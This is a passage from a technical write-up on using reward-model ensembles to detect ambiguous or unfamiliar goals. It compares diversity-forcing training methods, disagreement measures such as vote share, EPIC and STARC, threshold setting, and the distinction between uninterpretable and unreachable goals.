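Here θ⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the *d* trainable numbers in member *k*, θ⁽ᵏ⁾_init for their random starting values, and *n* for the number of comparisons. The first penalty keeps each member close to its starting point. The members agree where the data strongly favour an answer, because the data outweigh this penalty, but they keep their random differences where the data provide little guidance. The second penalty centres every member's scores around zero, so that different offsets don't look like disagreement.

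*RewardUQ* compares these heads with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Adapters can change the features inside the network, while heads can only combine its final features, so they cannot recover a feature that the frozen network has discarded.

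The comparison scored methods on a standard benchmark for being confident when right and unsure when wrong, and there was no clear winner. Adapters did better than heads on a general-purpose base model, but heads improved a lot when the base had been trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. The size and prior training of the base mattered most. In most settings the best method was a single linear head with an explicit posterior over its weights, rather than an ensemble.

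A base model that has already learned to judge responses may be a bad choice for this detector, because every ensemble member starts with the same judgements, including any wrong ones. It scored well, but the benchmark did not separate familiar goals from unfamiliar ones.

Giving the members different settings is an easy way to improve an ensemble. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that heads with the same adapter rank and the same rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) converged on similar predictions. Five heads with different settings gave a better signal of epistemic uncertainty than fifteen with identical settings. These heads classified concepts rather than predicting rewards, but the same problem could easily affect a reward ensemble.

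Pretraining a separate base model for each ensemble member is the most compute-intensive option. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) avoids new pretraining by comparing the answers of existing language models from different companies, each with seven to nine billion parameters. It argues that slightly altered copies of one model would be too similar to the original to expose its errors, whereas models from different companies reflect different design choices. A reward ensemble built this way would still require training each model on the preference data. The models were probably also pretrained on much of the same web text, so they aren't fully independent.

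### Why random seeds may never find the coin

Both "get the coin" and "go right" predict every reward in the original CoinRun levels. Training with different random seeds doesn't produce an even mix of the solutions that fit, because a network tends to learn the easiest useful feature first. Once that feature predicts the labels, hardly any error remains to push the network towards learning another. A different seed changes where training starts, but the same feature is usually still the easiest.

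If only one seed in a hundred led to "get the coin", an ensemble would need 299 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one such seed. The real proportion for CoinRun reward models is unknown. Langosco and colleagues showed that policies tend to go right, but a reward model only has to recognise a rewarded picture, and might learn the coin more easily than the wall. The members could then all agree on the coin, which would be correct but would still hide the ambiguity.

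Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, measured the problem in image classification. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds using only pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They then tested every combination of bird and background and recorded the accuracy on the worst one. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using a few new labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so apparently neither had learned to rely on the bird.

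Ensemble members can be too alike even when they don't all rely on a single simple feature. In a toy problem with three input features, Lee and colleagues found that separately trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, so an ensemble of them would disagree little.

### Forcing members apart

DivDis, proposed by Lee and colleagues, makes disagreement part of the training objective. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the new setting. In their running example, the training photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled photos include cows in the desert. DivDis trains several heads on a shared network to classify the training photos correctly but give different answers on the unlabelled ones. One head can then learn to classify the animal and another the background.

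Let *P_i*(*a*) be how often head *i* gives the answer *a* on the unlabelled examples, and *P_ij*(*a*, *b*) how often heads *i* and *j* give the answers *a* and *b* together. Training minimises

$$\sum_i E_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i M_i$$

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} P_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}, \qquad M_i = \sum_a P_i(a)\,\log_2\frac{P_i(a)}{Q(a)}$$

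The first term is the ordinary classification error on the labelled data. The second is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, meaning how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent, and is zero when these frequencies match. The third term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to an expected mix *Q*, so that a head can't minimise the second term by labelling every new picture a camel. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

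Suppose two heads each predict "reward" for half of a set of new CoinRun frames. Their mutual information is one bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one head's prediction determines the other's. It is zero only when the predictions are independent, which is roughly the case when one head detects the coin, the other detects the wall, and the coin's position is random. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over plain disagreement because a head and its exact opposite depend on the same feature.

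On the bird task, DivDis trained two heads and chose between them using 16 new labels for the pictures on which they disagreed most. The chosen head scored 82.4%. In another test, each picture joined a digit to a vehicle, and in the labelled pictures zeros always appeared beside cars and ones beside trucks. DivDis classified mismatched and matched pairs with over 75% accuracy, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as a normal one because it processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch.

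DivDis's advantage is smaller when the shortcut is imperfect. On the original bird dataset, which includes some landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, an older method called JTT scored 86.7% and DivDis scored 85.6%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, JTT scored 81.1% and DivDis scored 55.0%. In both comparisons, the methods' settings were tuned using labels that identified the difficult groups. DivDis did better when those labels were unavailable.

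All these tests used image classifiers in new situations. For an unfamiliar goal, the unlabelled data could be possible outcomes paired with the new instruction. If the instruction asked for a condolence letter in the form of a court filing, the data could be various draft letters paired with that request, and nobody would need to judge the drafts in advance. But the heads would need further training for each new goal, or training beforehand on a broad collection of unlabelled goals that happened to include similar ambiguities.

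Training members to disagree also risks false alarms. Lee and colleagues point out that the heads won't diverge if only one function fits the training data. But a large network can usually fit the same data in many ways, so the heads may disagree because of an interpretation that no person would consider. The heads also no longer approximate random draws from a posterior, so an 8-to-2 split doesn't mean an 80% probability. Before using such an ensemble, engineers would have to check how much its members disagree about familiar goals held back from training.

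### Sub-goals with different features

*Learning Transferable Sub-Goals by Hypothesizing Generalizing Features*, a submission to the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, applies forced difference to objectives that an agent then pursues. These objectives are *sub-goals*, or intermediate targets, such as reaching the foot of a ladder. The agent receives a reward of 1 when a classifier labels the sub-goal as reached, so the classifier serves as a simple reward model.

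One of its examples has two pictures of a room with coloured keys, the first labelled as a failure and the second as a success. Any of three rules would explain the labels: the red key must be gone, the yellow key must be on a particular square, or exactly two keys must be present. In a third picture, the red key is still there, the yellow key is gone, and there are two keys. This is a success only under the last rule. Ensemble members that had each learned a different rule would disagree about this picture, as the detector requires.

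To get such members, the researchers used an existing method called D-BAT. For each pair of members, it adds this penalty on unlabelled pictures:

$$-\alpha \log\big(p_i(1-p_m) + (1-p_i)\,p_m\big)$$

Here *p_i* and *p_m* are the probabilities that the two members assign to success, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is the probability that the members would give different answers. If both assign 0.9, this term is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7α. If one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, the term is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.2α. Unlike DivDis, this penalty rewards plain disagreement, but members that must also classify the labelled pictures correctly can still learn to use different features. On one picture from the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one member relied mainly on the ladder and the player, while another relied on lava below the floor.

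The game has ladders in many rooms that look different. With labelled examples from only one ladder, the best of six classifiers was about 20 percentage points more accurate on other ladders than a single network. Removing the D-BAT penalty barely changed this accuracy, so random starts provided useful variety here, unlike in the bird task. The penalty did help when agents learned to climb down by following the classifiers. Agents stopped closer to the foot of the ladder when the classifiers had data from one ladder, but this benefit disappeared once the classifiers had seen more ladders.

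Scoring only the best member is informative for the detector, because one correct member among wrong ones is enough to create disagreement. For most other purposes it would be misleading, because nobody knows in advance which member is best. The experiment didn't test whether disagreement could serve as a warning, and the room was unfamiliar rather than the sub-goal.

A second experiment used a grid world with a locked red door and three keys. The agent had three versions of each of five sub-goals and used the reward for completing the whole task to learn which versions to use. It learned to finish the task consistently, while two standard agents without the sub-goals failed. Choosing versions this way requires a correct reward in the new setting, which is missing when the goal is unclear.

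### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) came closest to building the required ensemble for the coin problem. Its Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) looks for different reward functions that all fit the original training data.

A standard agent first trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The labelled data for ACE came from such levels and showed which situations gave a reward and which did not. Each record combined the last two images of the game with a bar showing the agent's action. The ACE agent then explored 50 levels by moving mainly right, with the coin in random places, and saved the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information in these levels.

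From these data, ACE produced two hypotheses. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of both scores. For a second agent, a person could provide one bit of information by looking at a high-scoring image from each hypothesis and picking the one that showed the intended goal. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

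The researchers measured how often each agent got a randomly placed coin. Their baseline moved right, sometimes jumping, and picked up any coins in its path.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moving right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Maximising the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| After one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

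The standard agent's small gain probably came from avoiding monsters and lava, because it ran past coins and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tested the standard agent and the final ACE agent on 50,000 levels each, so the difference isn't due to chance in which levels were drawn. Some of it could still come from the ACE agent's extra 100,000 steps of practice on the new levels, because no comparison agent had the same practice with "go right" as its reward. However, that practice was very short compared with the original 200 million steps.

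The result shows that two learned reward functions can capture an ambiguity that ordinary training hides, and that a person can resolve it with very little effort. But ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it generates its hypotheses. The experiment covered one game with one ambiguity, between two goals that are easy to show in pictures. It also didn't test detection, because the researchers already knew the new levels were ambiguous, and the agent had seen 50 of them before anyone had to choose.

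## How to measure disagreement about a goal

The simplest way to turn an ensemble's scores into one number is to take their standard deviation. For *K* members, an outcome *y* and a goal *g*, it is

$$u(y,g)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(y,g)-\bar r(y,g)\big)^2}$$

where r̄ is the members' average score. According to *RewardUQ*, ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, and this spread is their usual measure. (*RewardUQ* divides by *K* − 1 instead of *K*, which raises every value by the same factor.) A detector could average *u* over the possible outcomes of a goal and flag the goal if the average is high.

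That detector can fail even in a tiny example. Three members score three outcomes, A, B and C, first under a familiar goal and then under an unfamiliar one.

| | Familiar goal (A, B, C) | Unfamiliar goal (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Member 2 | 1.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 |
| Member 3 | 1.8, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 |

Under the familiar goal, all three members rank A first, C second and B last. Member 2's scores are member 1's plus 1, and member 3's are double member 1's. Under the unfamiliar goal, each member ranks a different option first. Yet the average standard deviation is 0.44 for the familiar goal and 0.35 for the unfamiliar one, so the detector would flag the familiar goal first.

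Rescaling each member's scores to run from 0 to 1 fixes this:

$$\tilde r_k(y,g)=\frac{r_k(y,g)-\min_{y'} r_k(y',g)}{\max_{y'} r_k(y',g)-\min_{y'} r_k(y',g)}$$

Under the familiar goal, every member's scores become (1, 0, 0.125), so the standard deviation is zero. Under the unfamiliar goal, the members' scores become (1, 0, 0.125), (0, 1, 0.125) and (0.125, 0, 1), and the average standard deviation is 0.44.

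### Which differences are harmless

Whether an offset or a change of scale matters depends on what the scores are for. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function different kinds of feedback can reveal, given unlimited data. If people always pick the path with the higher total reward, multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes none of their choices, so those choices don't determine the scale. Choices with mistakes in the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes contain more information. They do determine the scale, because people err more often when two paths are close in value.

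So member 3's doubled scores do have some meaning. Member 3 predicts that people would choose A over B 83% of the time, while member 1 predicts 69%. The two members disagree about how strongly people prefer A, but a detector for unfamiliar goals mainly needs to measure whether they agree on which outcome is better.

By contrast, no amount of preference data determines the offset. If the members have different offsets for a prompt, even the median of their scores is meaningless, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. They added the centring penalty that *RewardUQ* also uses, but it acts only on training prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that offsets stay small on an unfamiliar prompt.

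Normalising each model's scores once over a whole dataset doesn't remove these offsets either, because they vary from prompt to prompt. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among a language model's responses, normalises within each prompt. For each scorer, it subtracts the mean of the candidate responses' scores and divides by their standard deviation. This requires having all the candidates before comparing scores, and it fails if a scorer gives them all the same score.

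In practice, offsets also carry some information. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses to many prompts, subtracted from each score the prompt's average over separately generated responses, and kept the top 30% across all prompts. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it made the selected responses less helpful for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The offsets apparently reflected how good the responses to each prompt were overall. A detector can ignore this information when it compares rankings, but will need it when every outcome looks equally bad.

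### Comparing choices and rankings

The offset cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so pairwise choices avoid it without any rescaling. By the Bradley–Terry formula, member *k* predicts that people would prefer outcome *a* to outcome *b* with probability σ(*r_k*(*a*, *g*) − *r_k*(*b*, *g*)).

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) measures disagreement by the variance of such probabilities across members. In the example, the variance averages 0.003 for the familiar goal and 0.022 for the unfamiliar one. The familiar goal's variance is above zero only because member 3 is more confident than the others.

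Counting votes removes differences in confidence as well. If *m_ab* of the *K* members score *a* above *b*, and there are no ties, the share of member pairs that rank the two outcomes in opposite orders is

$$D_{ab}(g)=\frac{2\,m_{ab}\,(K-m_{ab})}{K(K-1)}$$

The average over all pairs of outcomes is 0 for the familiar goal and 0.67 for the unfamiliar one, the highest value possible with three members.

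The same number is available from *Kendall's rank correlation*. For two members, this is the share of outcome pairs that they rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Its average over all pairs of members is 1 − 2*D*, where *D* is the average vote disagreement, so the unfamiliar goal scores −0.33. *Spearman's rank correlation* gives extra weight to outcomes that move a long way between two rankings. If *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of outcome *i* among *n* outcomes,

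$$\rho_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Eisenstein and colleagues used this version on five responses per prompt, averaged over pairs of reward models.

Votes have a weakness of their own, which is that they count near-ties in full. If a language model writes two equally good condolence letters, the members may split over them for trivial reasons. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *DT²*, faced a similar problem when training simulators to rank policies correctly. They replaced each vote with a smooth function of the gap in value. Applied to the gaps Δᵢ and Δⱼ that two members assign to the same pair of outcomes, it gives

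$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\alpha}\right)\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_j}{\alpha}\right)$$

where α sets how large a gap has to be before it counts as a clear preference. With α = 0.5, opposite gaps of 0.8 and −0.8 contribute −0.85, almost a full disagreement. Gaps of 0.02 and −0.02 contribute about −0.002. The gaps depend on each member's scale, so the scores need rescaling first.

A standard deviation can also mislead because it can be large even when every reward model scores an outcome highly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) warns that searching for responses on which two normalised reward models differ most can find responses that both score highly. It therefore searches for responses that one model scores high and the other low. Similarly, if two members both score an outcome as a success, a detector shouldn't stop the agent just because one scores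 it higher.

### Distances between reward functions

These measures assume that each outcome is complete and has a single score. In a game or a robot task, reward can arrive at every step, and two members can then differ by potential shaping, which does not change the best way to behave.

The *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removes shaping before it compares anything. With the goal held fixed, each member is an ordinary reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for taking action *a* in situation *s* and arriving in *s′*. EPIC first converts it to a standard form:

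$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The formula averages over randomly drawn actions *A* and situations *S* and *S′*. Suppose shaping gives situation *s* a bonus of 5. The reward for every step out of *s* then falls by 5. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving *s*, which also falls by 5, so the change cancels. The other two terms cancel the effects of bonuses at *s′* and of constant offsets.

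EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance does not depend on the rewards' scale, and is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If the agent makes only one choice, shaping can only add a constant offset, which does not affect the correlation, so ρ can be computed directly from the outcome scores. In the example, the average distance between members is 0 for the familiar goal and 0.86 for the unfamiliar one.

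A small EPIC distance also limits how much one reward function can lose when an agent follows the other's best policy:

$$G_{A}(\pi_A^*)-G_{A}(\pi_B^*)\;\le\;\frac{16\,K_{\mathcal D}\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

*G_A* is the total reward under *R_A*, π*_A* and π*_B* are the best policies for *R_A* and *R_B*, and ‖*R_A*‖₂ measures the size of the rewards in *R_A*. *K_𝒟* measures how badly the chosen steps under-represent those that the best policies take. The bound is usually far too loose to use for setting a threshold. On a board with 100 situations and four actions, choosing steps uniformly only guarantees that *K_𝒟* is at most 40,000.

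EPIC's standard form also needs rewards for steps that can't happen, because it draws the situations before and after a step independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model's training data contains nothing like that, so its score is close to arbitrary. In the detector, such scores would create disagreement about outcomes that don't matter. The paper's alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw steps that are at least roughly possible. In two simulated physical tasks with learned rewards, DARD was much better than EPIC at predicting how well the resulting policies performed.

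Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further with a family of distances called *Standardised Reward Comparison*. A STARC distance takes three steps. It converts each reward function to a standard form, divides the result by its size, and measures the distance between the two results. One possible standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

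where *V*^π(*s*) is the total reward expected from *s* under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. Subtracting these values removes shaping. Averaging over the situations *S′* that can follow an action removes one more harmless difference, which EPIC leaves in. In the earlier example of a button that leads to room A or room B, both reward functions give the same average reward for pressing it, so their STARC distance is zero. If the button now leads only to B, the distance has to use the new odds, or it will hide exactly the disagreement that matters.

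A STARC distance is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the possible loss from both sides. If *R*₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where *J*₁ is a policy's expected total reward under *R*₁ and *U* is a constant. There is also always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the same quantity. A large distance therefore means that optimising the wrong function could do real damage. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form.

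Skalse, Motwani and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Changing how EPIC measures size and distance cut its correlation to 0.052.

A detector should compare these distances only with distances it has estimated in the same way on familiar goals, because their absolute values can be misleading. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance to give a scale from 0 to 1, and places unrelated reward functions near 0.5. With Euclidean distance, however, perpendicular vectors of length one are √2 apart, which gives 0.71 after halving. Sampling adds a larger error. In a simulated robot arm, STARC's estimate for a reward and a shaped copy of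 it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance was 0. The estimates for a random reward and the opposite reward were 1.38 and 1.71, so STARC ranked the three correctly despite the errors in its values.

### The loss from following another member's plan

Members can disagree about many outcomes without this affecting what the agent should do, as in Armstrong's maze with a red door added. A measure based on plans ignores such disagreements. If π*ᵢ* is the best plan according to member *i*, its loss from following member *j*'s best plan is

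$$L_{ij}(g)=\frac{J_i(\pi_i)-J_i(\pi_j)}{\max_\pi J_i(\pi)-\min_\pi J_i(\pi)}$$

In the example, a plan is the choice of an outcome. Under the familiar goal, all members choose A, so the loss is 0. Under the unfamiliar goal, different members choose A, B and C, and the average loss is 0.94, close to the worst possible.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) used a similar measure to choose which questions to ask people about their preferences for a robot's route. The method looked for pairs of candidate reward functions where the best path under each scored poorly under the other. In simulations, it learned people's preferences faster than a method that chose questions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. The questions were also easier to answer.

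The measure requires a best plan for every member, which could mean training a policy for each one, although choosing from a fixed list of candidate plans takes much less computation. It also misses disagreement below the top choice. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. Both rankings lead the agent to A, but if A becomes unavailable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite. A detector that relies on plans therefore has to check again whenever the available options change.

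The measures give these results on the same scores:

| Measure | Familiar goal | Unfamiliar goal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of raw scores | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| The same, after subtracting each member's average | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| The same, after rescaling each member to 0–1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Variance of choice probabilities | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Share of opposite votes | 0 | 0.67 |
| Correlation distance | 0 | 0.86 |
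| Loss from another member's plan | 0 | 0.94 |

The share of opposite votes, with near-ties discounted, is probably the best starting point for a language model because it takes little compute and requires no model of an environment. For an agent that acts over many steps, the loss between plans most closely matches the detector's purpose.

### Which outcomes to compare

All these measures depend on which outcomes the members score. If the instruction is to put a red circle above a blue square, most random boards fail under any interpretation. Suppose that 3 boards in 100 have the circle two squares above the blue square, and the members split evenly on whether those three satisfy the instruction. The standard deviation of their yes-or-no scores is 0.5 on each of the three boards and 0 on the rest, so it averages only 0.015. Taking the maximum instead would let one strange board trigger a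 flag. A sensible compromise is to average only over outcomes that at least one member ranks near the top, since those are the outcomes an agent would pursue.

The outcomes also have to be possible and varied. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, for example from an agent that acts at random. A language model's own responses are the obvious source, but they may all be alike. For example, the model might be asked for a condolence letter in the form of a court filing and write ten ordinary condolence letters. The reward functions could agree perfectly on how to rank those letters, but this would not show whether they agree on how to weigh warmth against legal form.

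Formenti and colleagues trained two language models to produce more varied comparisons. One writes a response, and the second sees it and writes an alternative to make the ensemble disagree as much as possible. The first learns to write responses that make this harder. On new prompts, training raised the average variance from 0.0051 to 0.0139, and 33.7% of the comparisons exceeded a threshold that 10% of ordinary ones had exceeded. But high variance became a weaker sign of error. In about 30% of the comparisons above the threshold, the ensemble reversed the preference of the AI judge that supplied the labels, compared with roughly 44% before training. An engineer who searches for disagreement this way on new goals should run the same search on familiar ones for comparison, because otherwise almost everything will look unfamiliar.

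### When every score is close to zero

Reward models can appear to agree about an instruction when none of them has learned what it means. Suppose the grid-world agent is told to put the red circle "inside" a green ring, but the word "inside" never appeared in training. If every model in the ensemble gives every board a success probability of about 0.01, the raw standard deviation is tiny and the detector doesn't flag the instruction.

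Ensemble members trained on the same data might agree more as a goal becomes stranger. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions often drift towards one constant as their inputs become less familiar. The constant is usually close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input, which would be 0.05 if 5% of the training boards were successes. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the output depends mostly on terms that don't vary with the input. Kang and colleagues saw this across eight datasets of images and text, though not for inputs designed to fool the networks. They tested unfamiliar inputs rather than unfamiliar goals, but if the same thing happens with goals, the members would all drift towards roughly the same constant.

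Rescaling replaces this problem with another, because it magnifies small differences between scores that are all near zero. Suppose three members give scores of (0.01, 0.02, 0.01), (0.02, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.02). The average raw deviation is about 0.005, but after rescaling it is 0.47, higher than for the unfamiliar goal in the main example. Flagging the instruction would be correct if it were unknown, but a familiar instruction could produce the same scores if none of the sampled boards satisfied it. If a member's scores are all equal, rescaling divides by zero. STARC handles this case by leaving an all-zero reward unchanged, so two all-zero members are at distance zero and appear to agree.

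The detector therefore needs a separate check before it measures disagreement. It can compare the gap between each member's highest and lowest scores with the usual gap on familiar goals. If nearly all members have unusually small gaps, the detector should sample a wider range of outcomes. If the gaps are still small, it should flag that no member can distinguish success from failure. Small gaps can also occur because success is impossible, which is a different problem from not understanding the goal.

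The training data determine whether the level of the scores is useful. A reward model trained on labelled successes and failures gives probabilities, so a highest score of 0.01 means that it rates nothing as a likely success. If the model is trained only on comparisons, a low score might reflect only the prompt's offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski partly fixed this by training the model so that each prompt's average score matched people's average rating for that prompt. This improved selection across prompts in every training run, compared with omitting the averages or assigning them to the wrong prompts.

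### Setting the threshold

None of these measures has a natural cut-off. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) note in *OOD-RL-Bench* that disagreement is not a calibrated probability, so a value of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance that the goal is unfamiliar. In practice, one can set the threshold at a high percentile of the disagreement measured on familiar goals that the members did not train on. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of familiar goals will trigger a flag. Formenti and colleagues set their threshold this way, using the variance on ordinary responses.

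Bukharin and colleagues instead selected responses whose disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average. If disagreement followed a bell curve, this would select 2.5% of ordinary responses, but disagreement often has a long upper tail. In the experiment by Formenti and colleagues, the variance on ordinary responses had an average of 0.0051 and a median of 0.0024. Using a percentile as the threshold avoids assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

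The engineers should hold out every board paired with a given goal, such as "red circle above blue square". If they hold out only some of those boards, the members will have trained on the instruction itself and will agree more than they would on a new but ordinary goal. The engineers also need to hold out enough goals, because with 200, a threshold at the 95th percentile depends on the ten highest values, and the real false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

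### False alarms and rare goals

At a given threshold, a detector's *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar goals that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of familiar goals that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the *AUROC*, summarises the detector in one number. The AUROC equals the chance that a random unfamiliar goal has a higher disagreement score than a random familiar one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

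In a related task, Formenti and colleagues used the variance among five preference models to spot comparisons that the ensemble got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.670. Accuracy fell from 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest. Disagreement was clearly informative, but the ensemble was still right about most of the comparisons on which its members disagreed most. The prompts were new but came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so this did not test unfamiliar goals.

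The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar goals are, whereas the usefulness of a flag does. If a share *q* of goals are unfamiliar, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that a flag is right is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{q\,d}{q\,d+(1-q)\,f}$$

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 goals are unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar goals and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The absence of a flag is more reliable, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged goals, or about one in 940, are unfamiliar.

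If one goal in ten were unfamiliar, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. When unfamiliar goals are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few unfamiliar goals. With 100 unfamiliar goals in 10,000, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would reduce false alarms from 495 to 99. Even if the detector then caught only 60 of the unfamiliar goals, 38% of its flags would be correct, but the agent would go ahead with 40 goals it didn't understand instead of 10.

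## Goals the agent cannot interpret and goals it cannot reach

An agent can know which outcomes would satisfy a goal but be unable to bring one about, so it can fail even when every reward model scores the goal correctly. Suppose the agent in Armstrong's maze receives the instruction "go to the exit", and every exit in training was a red door. Four new mazes give the four combinations of whether the agent can interpret the goal and whether it can reach it.

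| | The agent can get there | The agent cannot get there |
|---|---|---|
| **Training settles the meaning** | A red door stands at the end of an open corridor | A red door stands behind a wall with no gap |
| **Training leaves the meaning open** | A blue door and a red window both stand in open corridors | A blue door and a red window both stand behind walls |

In both mazes with walls, the agent would wander about and never arrive, so its behaviour wouldn't show whether it knew where to go.

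A goal can be unreachable in a weaker or a stronger sense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a target feasible if the agent's own policy has some chance of reaching it within a time limit. *SUN* (2026), a method for choosing practice goals, considers goals that no policy in a given class can ever reach. Practice may help if the agent gets lost in a long corridor, but not if a solid wall blocks the goal.

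The right response depends on whether the agent cannot interpret a goal or cannot reach it. *CATWAY* (2026), which concerns robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, assigns a penalty to each response. For an ambiguous instruction, the penalty is 5 for executing, 3 for refusing and 0 for asking. For an infeasible one, it is 3 for executing, 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. In tests of *OntoPlan* (2026), a robot planner that can ask questions, the robot succeeded on one of ten ambiguous tasks when it received a fixed automatic reply and on eight when a user answered its questions. No answer would have helped with a task that the robot was physically unable to do.

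A system that relies on a single uncertainty score can confuse goals it cannot interpret with goals it cannot reach. *CLARA* (2023), a system for sorting commands to robots, labelled "organize the desk" as ambiguous for a cleaning robot, when the correct label was infeasible. It also labelled a vague command to a massage robot as infeasible because the command didn't mention a person.

### Learning what to do separately from how to do it

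The grid-world agent that Bahdanau and colleagues built in 2018 uses a reward model to interpret instructions and a separate policy network to carry them out. At each step, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the reward model estimates more than a 50% chance that the current board satisfies the instruction, and 0 otherwise. The reward model learns from a fixed set of successful boards and from boards the policy has produced, which count as failures.

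As the policy improves, more of those supposed failures are really successes. The researchers therefore used only the 25% of the policy's boards that the reward model scored lowest. With this fix, the reward model agreed with the true rule up to 99.5% of the time, and the agent followed 99.5% of its instructions.

To test the agent on new goals, the researchers held out 10% of the 990 possible instructions. The agent did as well on these as on the training instructions. However, every instruction is built with a simple grammar from the same few colours, shapes and relations, so the held-out instructions were probably new combinations of familiar words. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the reward model handles words that were not in its training data.

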